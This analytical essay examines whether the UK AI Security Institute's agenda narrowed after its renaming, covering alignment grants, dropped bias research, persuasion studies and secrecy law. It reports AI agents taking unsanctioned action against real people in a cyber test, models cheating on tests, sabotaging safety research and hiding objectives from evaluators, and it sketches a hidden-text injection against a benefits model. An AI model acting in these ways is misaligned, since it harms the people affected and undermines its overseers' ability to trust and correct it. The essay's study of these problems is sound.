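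On alignment, AISI's autonomous systems team studies whether models could escape human control and whether they would be inclined to try. It borrows methods from the nuclear and aviation industries, such as fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from an accident and work back through the failures that could have caused it. The team has also built 50 tasks that test the abilities an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet. The control team focuses on systems used inside AI companies, where a misaligned system might have access to sensitive code. AISI also studies how well AI companies can monitor their own systems for misbehaviour.

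The alignment team's work is the most theoretical. The team concentrates on honesty, reasoning that a dishonest system could hide everything else people need to know about its safety. It is looking for what it calls asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that if a process such as training has converged (roughly, settled on a stable result), then some claim about the system must be true, for example that it answers honestly. Such a proof is useful only if training does converge, so the team also studies how to show convergence and runs experiments to check that the theory applies to real models.

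One of the agenda's main subjects is debate, a method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question for a human judge who could not settle it alone. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than to expose. But in a known problem called obfuscated arguments, a dishonest debater can construct in polynomial time an argument that its honest opponent would need exponential time to refute. Polynomial time stays manageable as a problem gets larger, while exponential time soon becomes impractical, so the honest debater could know that the argument was wrong and still be unable to show the judge where. The team hoped to find versions of debate in which this trick fails.

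The AI Security Institute described the plan as an attempt to keep AI systems honest "as they scale past AGI to superintelligence", meaning beyond human ability in general. That aim is hard to present as cyber defence. The institute published the plan three months after its change of name, and would have had little reason to do so if it had given up on alignment.

The agenda also helps somewhat to locate GCHQ's influence. AISI names the NCSC as a partner in the cyber misuse and safeguards teams, as expected, and does not mention it in connection with alignment. However, AISI also wrote that its list of priority risks may change with input from "governments, society and national security". This gives the security agencies a recognised but not exclusive way to comment on priorities. If GCHQ has shaped the agenda, it has more likely done so by affecting how resources are divided among teams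 than by influencing the alignment team's mathematical work.

### What AISI published before and after the renaming

AISI's blog is a rough but complete list of what the institute has chosen to announce. It had 97 posts from 5 February 2024 to 26 October 2026, 25 before the renaming and 72 after. In the table below, a post counts as cyber if its title or the short summary beneath contains that word, alone or in a compound such as "cybercrime". It counts under alignment and control if the same text contains "alignment", "misalignment", "control", "oversight", "sabotage" or "sandbagging" (deliberate underperformance by a model in a test). The count excludes one post that mentions access controls for biology software, which is a different sense of "control".

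| Period | All posts | Cyber | Alignment and control |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 to the renaming | 25 | 2 (8%) | 1 (4%) |
| Renaming to 19 February 2026 | 36 | 2 (6%) | 8 (22%) |
| After 19 February 2026, to 26 October | 36 | 12 (33%) | 4 (11%) |

In the year after the renaming, AISI announced far more work on alignment and control than before, and no more on cyber. These announcements count against the idea that alignment was pushed aside when the name changed. The move towards cyber came abruptly a year later. No AISI post had "cyber" in its title until late February 2026, and ten have had it since.

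The date dividing the last two rows is somewhat arbitrary. It marks the last dated post before the first cyber title, which makes the contrast as sharp as possible. Without that division, both topics' shares of posts grew by similar amounts after the renaming, cyber from 8% to 19% and alignment and control from 4% to 17%.

The rise in 2026 has two obvious explanations, which are hard to separate. One is that AI models became much better at hacking, which gave AISI more to announce. Several of the posts are about particular models, including Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The other is that Adam Beaumont of GCHQ was running AISI until August 2026. The timing fits his tenure quite well, since only one of the nine posts after 23 July 2026 mentions cyber, but nine posts are too few to support a conclusion.

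The first explanation is more convincing, because AISI kept funding and publishing alignment research while Beaumont was director. It announced its largest set of alignment grants, published tests of whether models would sabotage safety research, and released a study of whether AI systems will become harder to oversee. A director who wanted to turn the institute away from alignment could have delayed or played down this work. GCHQ's expertise may still have made it easier for AISI to respond when the hacking results became alarming.

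Counting words also makes the subjects look more separate than they are. One of the cyber posts describes an incident in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a cyber test. Another is about models that cheated in cyber tests. Both are arguably about alignment, because the models did things nobody had asked them to do. Two more posts from 2026 are about models that act against instructions, but these posts contain none of the words on the list. Including all four would raise the count for alignment and control from 4 to 8 of the last 36 posts.

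Counting blog posts is a poor way to measure effort, because a short announcement counts as much as two years of research. Counting academic papers would be better, but the only published figure is for one conference. The AI Security Institute's *UKAISI at NeurIPS 2025* (2025) announced ten papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, on subjects ranging from misuse safeguards to loss of control.

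### The case that the agenda has narrowed

The table does support one of the critics' complaints, about the prominence of cyber work. In late 2024 AISI described its tests of new Anthropic and OpenAI models simply as pre-release evaluations. In spring 2026 the equivalent posts were about the "cyber capabilities" of Mythos and GPT-5.5. Someone who knew AISI only from that spring's announcements could reasonably have thought it was a cyber security laboratory.

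The criminal misuse team is further evidence of a narrower agenda only if it replaced other work. AISI was advertising for someone to lead the team's work in July 2025, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025). In *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?*, AISI justified the effort by pointing out that criminals were already using AI for impersonation scams and cybercrime. But AISI also described its societal resilience work, which covers subjects such as the labour market and overreliance on AI, as a new activity for 2025.

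Seth and Sankarapu make a more fundamental criticism in their May 2026 position paper, *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. They argue that governments increasingly ask for proof that an AI system has no hidden objectives and will not escape control, but the usual tests cannot provide it. A model that hides an objective whenever it recognises a test will produce the same test results as a model that never had the objective, so better tests of behaviour do not solve the problem.

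Seth and Sankarapu's preferred remedy is to add evidence from inside the model. They cite an experiment in which simple detectors, reading a model's internal activity, caught 95 to 99% of deceptive answers at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The researchers who ran it had access that outside testers usually lack, including to the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves. Seth and Sankarapu do not think such methods can yet provide proof on their own.

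They describe a "verification retreat" in which some of the largest AI companies have given up ambitious attempts to work out how models function internally, and governments have moved away from checking for catastrophic risks before release as the main public purpose of their institutes. They cite AISI's new name as one example of the change in governments.

This is weak evidence about AISI. Seth and Sankarapu write about the public framing of safety institutes, and they say that behavioural testing, including AISI's, has grown. They do not blame a signals agency. AISI had also begun in July 2025 to publish research on the internal workings of models, the kind of work whose decline they regret. Some companies have made the retreat they describe, but they show little evidence of it at AISI beyond the change of name.

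Their argument does help explain why cyber results are so prominent. A test can show that a model is able to break into a network, because the model either gets in or it doesn't. But no test of behaviour can show in the same way that a model has no hidden objective. An institute that funded both subjects equally would still produce clearer and more newsworthy results about hacking, so cyber's share of headlines is likely to overstate its share of the work.

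### The Alignment Project

The strongest evidence that alignment research was not sidelined is a grant programme called the Alignment Project. The AI Security Institute (AISI) had moved in this direction within a month of the renaming. Its *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, from March 2025, advertised for alignment and control researchers and described a new fund with grants of up to £200,000 for academics and nonprofit organisations. AISI wanted alignment research as well as control research because, it warned, control methods would probably stop working once AI systems became capable enough.

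The Alignment Project followed in July 2025 with more than £15 million. By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, according to the AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI had received over 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and chosen 60. The average grant is therefore about £450,000. AISI's *The Alignment Project* gives the range as £50,000 to £1 million. Some winners could also get computing time and advice from AISI's alignment team.

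The projects vary widely. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI systems, including the effects of letting a system remember or making it forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are trying to make the outcome of training more predictable. None of these is a cyber security project, and it is hard to imagine a signals agency choosing them if it wanted public money to go only to work on attacks.

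The sum is large next to AISI's annual budget, but it cannot be treated as a share of that budget because fifteen other organisations also contributed. They include the Canadian institute, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and several charities. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gives the company's contribution as about £5.6 million, roughly a fifth of the total. AISI has not published its own contribution, so the programme is better evidence of its ability to attract money for alignment than of how it spends its budget. AISI also tests the models of some of the companies that fund the programme, which raises a concern unrelated to GCHQ.

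The programme's future is also unclear. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote that applications for the next round would open that summer. By August it was telling applicants, without giving a reason, that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to offer other academic grants. A single round of 60 grants is hard to reconcile with the charge that AISI sidelined alignment in 2025, but a critic could fairly ask what has replaced the programme.

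### Loss of control reaches ministers

By the autumn of 2026, ministers were talking about loss of control much more than in February 2025, when the press release on the renaming did not mention it. On 12 October the government said it would consider the risk as part of its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a proposed law to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026).

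The government also planned to look at how organisations could report near misses (incidents that almost caused harm). Aviation authorities have long collected such reports because near misses are more common than crashes and often have the same causes. The NCSC and AISI were working together on how to respond to a serious incident involving AI agents, which might spread faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for. Ministers also promised to support AI verification, which means checking companies' claims about how they developed and tested their systems, with details to follow in the coming months.

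So far these are only plans. The Cabinet Office wrote that the government would "explore" changes and work out the details with Parliament and technical experts. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told companies not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, but this was an appeal, not a legal duty. A cyber resilience law is also an odd place to address alignment, because it could help a hospital prepare for a misbehaving AI agent without requiring developers to make their agents behave better.

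Still, the October plans are evidence against the view that the signals agency wants to keep loss of control off the agenda. The NCSC, GCHQ's defensive side, co-published the announcement and seems to have accepted that an AI system could itself be a danger, not only a tool for human attackers.

AISI went further in a letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham dated 29 November. Its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, warned that companies were already using AI to build their next models and that this was speeding up development. They stressed their uncertainty but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They also wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations", with no reliable evidence that they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace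 human control, calls for global action* (2026). *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they added that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend, which is the alignment problem.

Burnham read from the letter the next day before the Liaison Committee, the senior MPs who question the prime minister. Byrne asked him about AI systems that improve other AI systems without human involvement, and published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The government made it a "core principle" that people must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Burnham planned to seek an international agreement when Britain hosted the G20 in 2027.

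At the same hearing, Burnham also said there was evidence that AI had assisted an attack on the work and pensions ministry the week before, and that there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. But by the end of 2026, ministers were paying at least as much attention to loss of control as to cyber attacks.

The letter is a limited defence of AISI's record. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote it three months after Beaumont had left, so it cannot show what the institute would have told a prime minister while a GCHQ official was in charge. It also shows concern about alignment but not how much AISI spends on it. A critic could even use the letter to argue that if there are still no reliable methods after three years of work, alignment should have had more of the budget all along.

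### Alignment as a security threat

A subtler charge is that alignment has survived at AISI only because AISI presents it as a threat. There is some truth in this. AISI's research agenda introduces alignment as the problem of preventing highly capable systems from "circumventing safeguards and causing harm". In the call for applications to the grant programme, also titled *The Alignment Project*, AISI asked how to stop AI systems from taking actions that "pose risks to our collective security", and how to design systems that would not attempt them. In March 2025, it had advertised its alignment jobs as a way to "counter loss of control".

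This language could have arisen without GCHQ's influence, since many alignment researchers outside government have much the same worry, and AISI was already studying loss of control when it still had "safety" in its name. The framing probably also helps alignment researchers get funding, because ministers will more readily pay to prevent a catastrophe than to prove theorems about debate. The research is also broader than the language suggests. For example, if Silverstein and Ganguli make training more predictable, their work will be useful even to people who don't worry about hostile AI systems.

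The framing leaves gaps, though. Alignment is supposed to serve the intentions of both developers and users, who often want different things. A shopping assistant might steer customers towards the products on which its owner makes the most profit. It is doing exactly what the developer wanted, and it hasn't escaped anyone's control or attacked anyone, but for the customer it is still misaligned. The same is true of a system that tells people what they would like to hear, or one that follows a badly chosen target too literally and makes a public service slightly worse for everyone who uses it.

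AISI does study some of these problems under other headings. Its human influence team published a paper in April 2026 on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users. The team has also planned research on whether people benefit from AI advice about health, relationships and careers. Bergemann and Morris are studying how AI systems adapt to what users want over time.

None of the objectives that AISI published for its alignment team covers research on whose intentions should come first when they conflict. The objectives are about honesty, oversight and reliable training, all of which would help a developer build a system that does what the developer wants. An alignment team that worked on the shopping assistant would soon have to decide what counts as fair treatment of the customer, which is close to the work on bias that Kyle said AISI's scientists would not do.

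## Bias, discrimination and other societal harms

Ministers said publicly that AISI would not work on bias, so this is the critics' best-documented charge. Here, an AI system is biased if it treats some groups of people worse than others without good reason. Bias becomes discrimination when, for example, an employer relies on the system's output to reject a job applicant.

### What the government dropped

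In the 2023 founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) listed six subjects for AISI's evaluations of societal impacts: psychological impacts, privacy harms, manipulation and persuasion, biased outputs and reasoning, effects on democracy and trust in institutions, and systemic discrimination. AISI would do some of this work after companies released their models, using usage data and incident reports.

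In a press release of 14 February 2025, the UK government said that AISI "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle was a little softer in his written statement ten days later, saying that the team's work "doesn't centre on" deciding what counts as bias and discrimination. Neither text forbids AISI researchers to test models for bias, and neither mentions privacy, persuasion or misinformation. The government dropped research into whether AI treats people unfairly, but it is an exaggeration to say that it dropped societal harms altogether.

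A DSIT spokesperson then denied that anything had been lost, saying that "bias and freedom of speech have never been priorities for the Institute", according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a ‘downgrade’ of ethics standards*. This is true of freedom of speech, but it is wrong about official policy on bias, because DSIT had put biased outputs in a box headed "Evaluation priorities". The claim about bias may still be a fair description of what AISI's staff had been doing.

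### The objections

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches how data and AI affect society, was "deeply concerned" that the government had "explicitly cut out" bias from AISI's scope. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that he told journalists the government had earlier committed to tackling such harms through AISI, and that it was now unclear whether the government had any other plan. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against AI. The institute had some stake in the matter, since DSIT had named it in 2023 among the organisations whose work AISI's societal evaluations would build on.

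Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking charity Full Fact, called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations in AI development". He mainly argued that if the government takes no interest in the data that companies use to train their models, it leaves decisions about that data to the most powerful internet platforms. He also told UKTN that security and transparency support each other and that it was "simply incorrect" to leave transparency and bias out of AI safety.

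Both men criticised the government for its choice, but neither blamed GCHQ, the NCSC or any other intelligence agency. Immediately after excluding bias, the press release says AISI will work with the "national security community" and build on the NCSC's expertise. This placement may suggest that the agencies wanted the exclusion, but the sentence only describes who would help with the remaining work.

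### Where the work on bias went

Kyle had told Chi Onwurah that DSIT would deal with bias elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance.

The Fairness Innovation Challenge was a small grant competition that ended in March 2025, a month after Kyle cited it in his letter. It opened on 16 October 2023, before AISI existed, and closed to applicants that December, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2023). The Open University, one of the winners, reports that four of 75 submissions received funding. The four shared a little over £465,000, about the size of an average grant from AISI's Alignment Project.

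The department published the results nine months later in *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (DSIT, 2025), and they were good value. The company Coefficient Systems tested nine language models on job applications. It produced sets of CVs that were nearly identical except for the applicants' names, asked each model to rank them for four jobs, and repeated the exercise 200 times per job. The models showed racial and gender bias, but the direction depended on the job. One model tended to prefer women for a human resources post and men for a software engineering post.

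King's College London examined a model that hospitals were piloting to predict cardiac arrest and found, using more than 10,000 patient records, that it did worse for people with short medical histories, including younger patients and emergency admissions. The Open University found varying levels of gender and disability bias in a system that predicts which students need help. The Alan Turing Institute tested a model that judges the tone of financial news and found no significant difference between its treatment of richer and poorer parts of the world, although the model was inconsistent in other ways. DSIT concluded that every project had detected "some level of bias", which overstates the Turing's result. It called the findings a foundation for future work but did not announce another round of funding alongside them.

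AI assurance has had more money but has moved away from bias. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, which was responsible for assurance, had also launched the Fairness Innovation Challenge when it was called the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. DSIT broke up the unit three weeks before Kyle's speech in Munich. The unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) says its assurance work went to a new AI Opportunities Unit and its work on responsible AI in public services went to the Government Digital Service, which runs the state's shared online systems.

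The minister Ian Murray told Parliament that October that the unit had had about 33 full-time staff. In *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*, Murray (2025) said there was "no direct equivalence" between the unit's functions and those of the Government Digital Service. In another answer a day earlier, Murray had listed the same service among the places where the unit's work continued. Both answers could be true if the staff moved and then took on different tasks, but it is hard to tell from them who was working on bias.

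DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) announced an £11 million fund in September 2025 for new ways to identify and deal with risks from "high-capability AI systems". It mentions bias mostly as one kind of audit that a private firm might offer. The largest known commitment since then is a contract with the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, to run a Centre for AI Measurement from April 2026 to March 2030. DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026) puts the contract's value at £10.5 million before tax, and its description of the work again emphasises highly capable systems and does not mention bias. ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* describes the centre as part of the £11 million fund, which would have very little left for anything else if the whole contract comes out of it.

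Some evidence points the other way. Metrology News, a trade publication, reported that the centre's tools should help organisations measure fairness and transparency as well as safety. A consortium that DSIT supports began work in June 2026 on a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for people who check AI systems, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). Both could eventually lead to better audits for bias, though neither involves testing a system now.

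The department that was supposed to deal with bias instead of AISI no longer had that job after DSIT was broken up in July 2026. The fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* describes the Government Digital Service's move to the culture department but does not mention AI assurance.

On this record, publicly funded research into AI bias mostly stopped rather than moving elsewhere, and Birtwistle was right to doubt whether there was a plan. The Challenge would probably have ended in March 2025 whatever Kyle had said, so AISI's exclusion of bias did not end it. But Kyle said bias would be handled through a competition in its last weeks and the work of a team that had just ceased to be separate, and the funding that followed went largely to research on the kind of advanced systems AISI already studies.

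### Persuasion

AISI continued to study several other societal harms, and its research on persuasion is among the most substantial anywhere. In a study published in Science in December 2025, AISI researchers and university colleagues examined how far a chatbot can change people's political opinions and what makes it more persuasive.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, July 2025 version) describes three experiments with 76,977 participants in total. British adults rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models, and then rated the statements again. The researchers told the model to argue for a particular position on one of 707 issues, using one of eight strategies such as storytelling or appeals to the person's moral values. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The average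 conversation lasted nine minutes.

The most persuasive model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinion by nearly 12 points compared with the control group. Conversation was 41 to 52% more persuasive than a short written message from the same kind of model. Among participants in the first experiment, 36 to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that chatbots gained less than half a point of persuasion on average from tailoring arguments to each person, the method many people worry will be used to manipulate voters. Using ten times as much computing to train a model added about 1.6 points, and training a model specifically to persuade added more. In the most successful method, the model drafted at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. This raised a small,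 freely available model from about 6 points to 9, level with or ahead of a much larger commercial model, so a group without much money could build a persuasive chatbot.

Telling a model to provide facts and evidence was the best of the eight strategies, 27% more effective than telling it to be persuasive. The researchers used AI and professional fact-checkers to assess 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?* warns against concluding that false claims persuade better than true ones. A model that tries to include more facts may simply run out of reliable ones. It is also unclear how many people would spend nine minutes arguing about politics with a chatbot unpaid. The lead author's follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), found AI more effective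 than expert human persuaders.

Research on persuasion may have survived the change of remit because persuasion is easy to describe as a security problem. Hackenburg and colleagues mention people who might use persuasive models to stir up unrest in a rival country, whereas a biased recruitment tool involves no comparable adversary. However, the findings are just as useful to someone worried about an ordinary company whose chatbot misleads its customers.

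### Emotional reliance and the systemic safety grants

Emotional reliance on a chatbot for comfort or company is harder to present as a security threat. AISI published research in September 2024 on whether people want AI to be more human-like, and its later work on sycophancy is related, since people easily become attached to a companion that always agrees. This work counts against the idea that AISI studies only harms with a perpetrator.

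The AI Security Institute's (AISI) first grant programme is on what it calls systemic safety, which means protecting the services and institutions that are starting to depend on AI. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reported initial funding of £4 million, due to rise to £8.5 million. More than 300 teams applied. According to AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience*, outside reviewers shortlisted 82 applications and AISI chose 20, with grants of up to £200,000 each.

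The winning projects have little to do with espionage. One prepares trade union members for AI in the workplace, another examines AI in judges' decisions, and a third looks at the privacy risks of AI in wearable devices. None has bias or discrimination in its title, though a Cambridge project on the ethical use of AI in the public sector could well cover both.

The programme seems to have stalled after that. Twenty grants of £200,000 come to £4 million at most, so this round cannot have used the larger sum. The original call, the AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, offered 12 months of funding and promised "more substantial awards" in later rounds. By spring 2025 the AI Security Institute had closed applications and the 20 projects were under way, so most should have finished by late 2026. It is unclear whether a second round took place. AISI's next fund, opened in March 2025,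 gave cyber attacks and misuse as examples of what it would support, although it also mentioned AI failures in finance, healthcare and energy.

### One model, two tests

To see the practical effect of excluding bias, suppose the government uses an AI model to read applications for a disability benefit. The model approves most claims immediately and sends the doubtful ones to an official, which delays payment by several weeks.

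A misuse test would look for ways to cheat or attack the system. Testers might use a chatbot to invent a medical history that the model would accept. They might hide text in the small print of an uploaded letter telling the model to approve the claim, or try to make the model reveal another claimant's details. They would count how often each trick worked and suggest defences. AISI's criminal misuse and safeguards teams already do similar work.

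A discrimination test would assume that everyone is honest. The testers could borrow Coefficient's method and submit the same 1,000 claims twice, changing only the names, so that the first set appears to come from white British claimants and the second from British Pakistanis. Suppose the model sends 80 claims from the first set and 120 from the second to an official. The groups' immediate approval rates are almost equal, with the second group's rate at 96% of the first's (880 approvals against 920), but the second group is delayed 50% more often. The testers have to decide which comparison matters, and that is as much a judgement about fairness as a technical one.

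Changing names would also miss some kinds of bias. If the model treats gaps in employment history as suspicious, it will delay many carers' claims, whatever their names are. To find that bias, the testers would need to compare how often the model wrongly flagged honest people from different groups in real claims. They would also need data on claimants' sex, ethnicity and disabilities, which public bodies often have not recorded or are nervous about using.

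The model could pass the misuse test and still fail this one. No public body is clearly responsible for running it. The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays most benefits, would have to run it or hire a firm to do so. The Equality and Human Rights Commission can challenge unlawful discrimination, and the Information Commissioner's Office oversees the use of personal data. Both advised the Fairness Innovation Challenge, but the commission says its continuing work on AI focuses on areas where the risk is greatest and where it is well placed to make a difference, which falls far short of routinely testing the government's models.

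The July 2026 reorganisation split the responsibilities up further. The government's equality office moved to the housing department, and the Public Sector Fraud Authority moved to Work and Pensions, which would also have to check whether its own search for fraud was unfair to claimants. AISI now shares the Cabinet Office with the officials responsible for getting the public sector to use AI. It has the technical staff to run both tests, and those officials have a reason to want the results, but its remit still favours the first test.

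### A divide older than the institute

Research on dangerous or uncontrollable AI, usually called AI safety, has long been separate from research on unfair AI, usually called AI ethics. Many in AI ethics think attention to speculative catastrophes takes money and talent away from people AI is already harming. Some engineers reply that demands for justice are too vague to build into a model.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure the separation between AI safety and AI ethics research. They used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 45% were purely about safety, 46% were purely about ethics, and under 10% mixed the two. They then mapped co-authorship, leaving out anyone with only one paper. By their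 measure, 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same category.

The split is real but less complete than that figure suggests. Just over half of the 4,564 authors on the map used both safety and ethics terms across their papers. Roytburg and Miller also stress that a few well-connected people connect the two fields, with the top 1% of authors on 58% of the shortest routes between them. But the figure was still 53% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of that concentration comes from the general shape of academic networks. A better sign of separation is that only 16.9% of safety and ethics authors could reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5% after shuffling.

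Roytburg and Miller combine all six years in these figures, so the figures cannot show whether the gap widened after GCHQ's director joined the taskforce's board in 2023 or after the renaming. But a British signals agency cannot plausibly have caused the divide, because much of their material predates both events, they trace the two traditions to work from well before AISI existed, and the conferences are international. An institute that recruited heavily from one side of the divide might have neglected bias without anyone telling it to, and AISI advertises that it has senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, companies with large safety teams.

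The divide between safety and ethics researchers does not explain why ministers made the neglect of bias official policy. In 2023 DSIT had planned for AISI to draw on organisations that work on AI ethics, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and two university programmes on responsible AI. That would have given the two groups a reason to work together on the same models, with access that few academics have. Once bias was outside its remit, AISI had much less reason to involve these organisations.

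## Classification, secrecy and published research

Critics also argue that working with intelligence agencies makes public research secret. This would matter whatever AISI studied, because its founding paper gave it the job of informing academics and the public as well as governments and companies. GCHQ has no such job. When GCHQ gives AISI information, GCHQ's secrecy rules still apply, and British law protects AISI's copy almost as strongly as GCHQ's own files.

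### Classification, clearance and need-to-know

The British government classifies its information at three levels. Most of it is Official, including a good deal that is sensitive. Secret is for material that needs protection from highly capable attackers such as foreign intelligence services, and Top Secret is for material whose release could cause widespread loss of life or threaten the country's security.

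People need clearance to work with material at the higher classification levels. The "security check" that the government required of AISI's director allows regular access to Secret material and occasional, supervised access to Top Secret. GCHQ's staff need developed vetting, which includes a long interview about their finances, relationships and habits. Even people with the right clearance may read a document only if their work requires it, a rule known as need-to-know.

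GCHQ's *Application for renewal of warrant GPW/1160* (2008), a leaked request to the foreign secretary about altering commercial software, carries several of these restrictions at once. It is marked Top Secret, with a code word that limits it to an approved list of readers and the words "UK EYES ONLY", which exclude even close allies. It also has a note instructing staff to refer any freedom of information request for the paper to GCHQ, so the agency expected a say in its release even after sending it to another department.

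Secrecy can spread to AISI's own work in much the same way. A report normally takes the highest classification of anything in it, and the body that supplied a secret normally decides whether anyone else may publish it. If a 40-page AISI report includes one Secret paragraph from GCHQ, AISI has to restrict the whole report or take the paragraph out. Removing the paragraph is easy if it is background, but may be impossible if AISI designed the test around it.

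### An imagined joint test

Suppose AISI and the NCSC test whether a new AI model can break into a hospital's network. AISI builds the cyber range, and the NCSC describes a method that a hostile state's hackers have used. The model gets in on 3 of 10 attempts. AISI wants to publish the result, but it means little without the NCSC's description, which is classified Secret. AISI tells the model's developer and a few ministers, and the report stays unpublished.

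A university researcher hears about the test and asks for the success rate under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, which lets anyone request information that public bodies hold. The Act does not cover GCHQ, so the request goes to the Cabinet Office, AISI's parent department. Officials there turn to section 23, which exempts information that a listed security body supplied "directly or indirectly", or that "relates to" such a body. The exemption covers the NCSC, even though it only does defensive work, because it is part of GCHQ, which is on the list.

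Most exemptions require officials to weigh the public interest in secrecy against the public interest in disclosure. Section 23 is absolute, so officials can skip this step. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the Act, explains in its guidance *Section 23* that they also do not have to show that release would cause harm.

The NCSC's description is plainly exempt. The figure of 3 in 10 is more arguable, because AISI's staff produced it. The courts read "relates to" widely enough to include indirect connections, but a connection can be too remote, and the ICO expects officials to consider separating out information where it is. The ICO's example is a request for the government's legal advice on a drone strike in Syria that killed two British citizens. The Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals in these disputes, found that officials could separate out some advice that section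 23 did not cover. The advice stayed secret under other exemptions. The researcher might get the success rate on similar reasoning, especially if AISI had tried several attack methods and only one came from the NCSC.

Officials could also refuse to say whether the report exists. Section 23 allows this if confirming or denying its existence would probably reveal something about a security body. The ICO does not accept such a refusal as an automatic response to every request that touches on national security, and denying that a report exists would reveal little about GCHQ if AISI might have run the test alone.

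If the Cabinet Office refuses, the researcher can complain to the ICO and then appeal to a tribunal. But the ICO sometimes accepts a written explanation from a senior official who has seen the material, without looking at it. A minister can also sign a certificate stating that the information came from a security body or relates to one, which is conclusive unless an appeal against it succeeds. The researcher may then have to wait until the record is at least 20 years old and in the National Archives. At that point officials have to weigh the public interest, though they can still give a lot of weight to protecting the agencies.

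The refusal may not even reveal whether GCHQ was involved. Section 24 covers other information that must stay secret "for the purposes of safeguarding national security" (quoted in the ICO's *How sections 23 and 24 interact*). No information can fall under both sections, but the Upper Tribunal ruled in *FCDO v Information Commissioner, Williams and Others (Sections 23 and 24)* (2021) that the government may cite them "in the alternative", which leaves the requester unsure which one applies. Freedom of information requests are therefore a poor way to find out how much GCHQ contributes to AISI's research.

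### What happened to real requests

There seems to be no published case in which officials used section 23 to refuse a request about AISI's tests. In September 2024, a requester asked how AISI chose the guests for an invitation-only conference it was organising in San Francisco, and how much public money it would spend. DSIT's *Response* (2024) came within a week and gave part of the information. DSIT also received a request for the interest declarations that Matt Clifford, a former AISI adviser, had filed for that role. Both requests were about how AISI is run and had little to do with secret research.

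While DSIT was AISI's parent department, it used the national security exemption in section 24 for a request on another subject, the 2024 general election. The ICO rejected a complaint against the department in *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025), though DSIT released more of the information during the investigation.

A closer comparison with AISI's work involves the Home Office rather than an intelligence agency. Someone asked the department for its evaluation of AI tools it had piloted for processing asylum applications. The ICO decided in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) that the department could withhold the evaluation because it concerned policy still in development and included information that others had provided in confidence. A department can therefore keep an AI evaluation secret without relying on section 23.

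However, requesters have a better chance when a tribunal can consider the public interest. SCL's *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools* describes a case against the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), which had refused to say whether it held records about its use of generative AI. The requester argued that HMRC's opaque approach was discouraging legitimate claims and that letters with American spellings and inconsistent reasoning were damaging taxpayers' trust. The tribunal found that these concerns outweighed HMRC's speculative claims of harm and ordered it to answer. The tribunal could not have weighed these concerns if section 23 had applied.

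### Public-key cryptography

GCHQ kept a major scientific discovery secret for more than two decades. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to safely share a secret key, the information used to lock and unlock the messages. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ showed that, in principle, the recipient could instead publish one key for locking messages and keep a different one secret for unlocking them.

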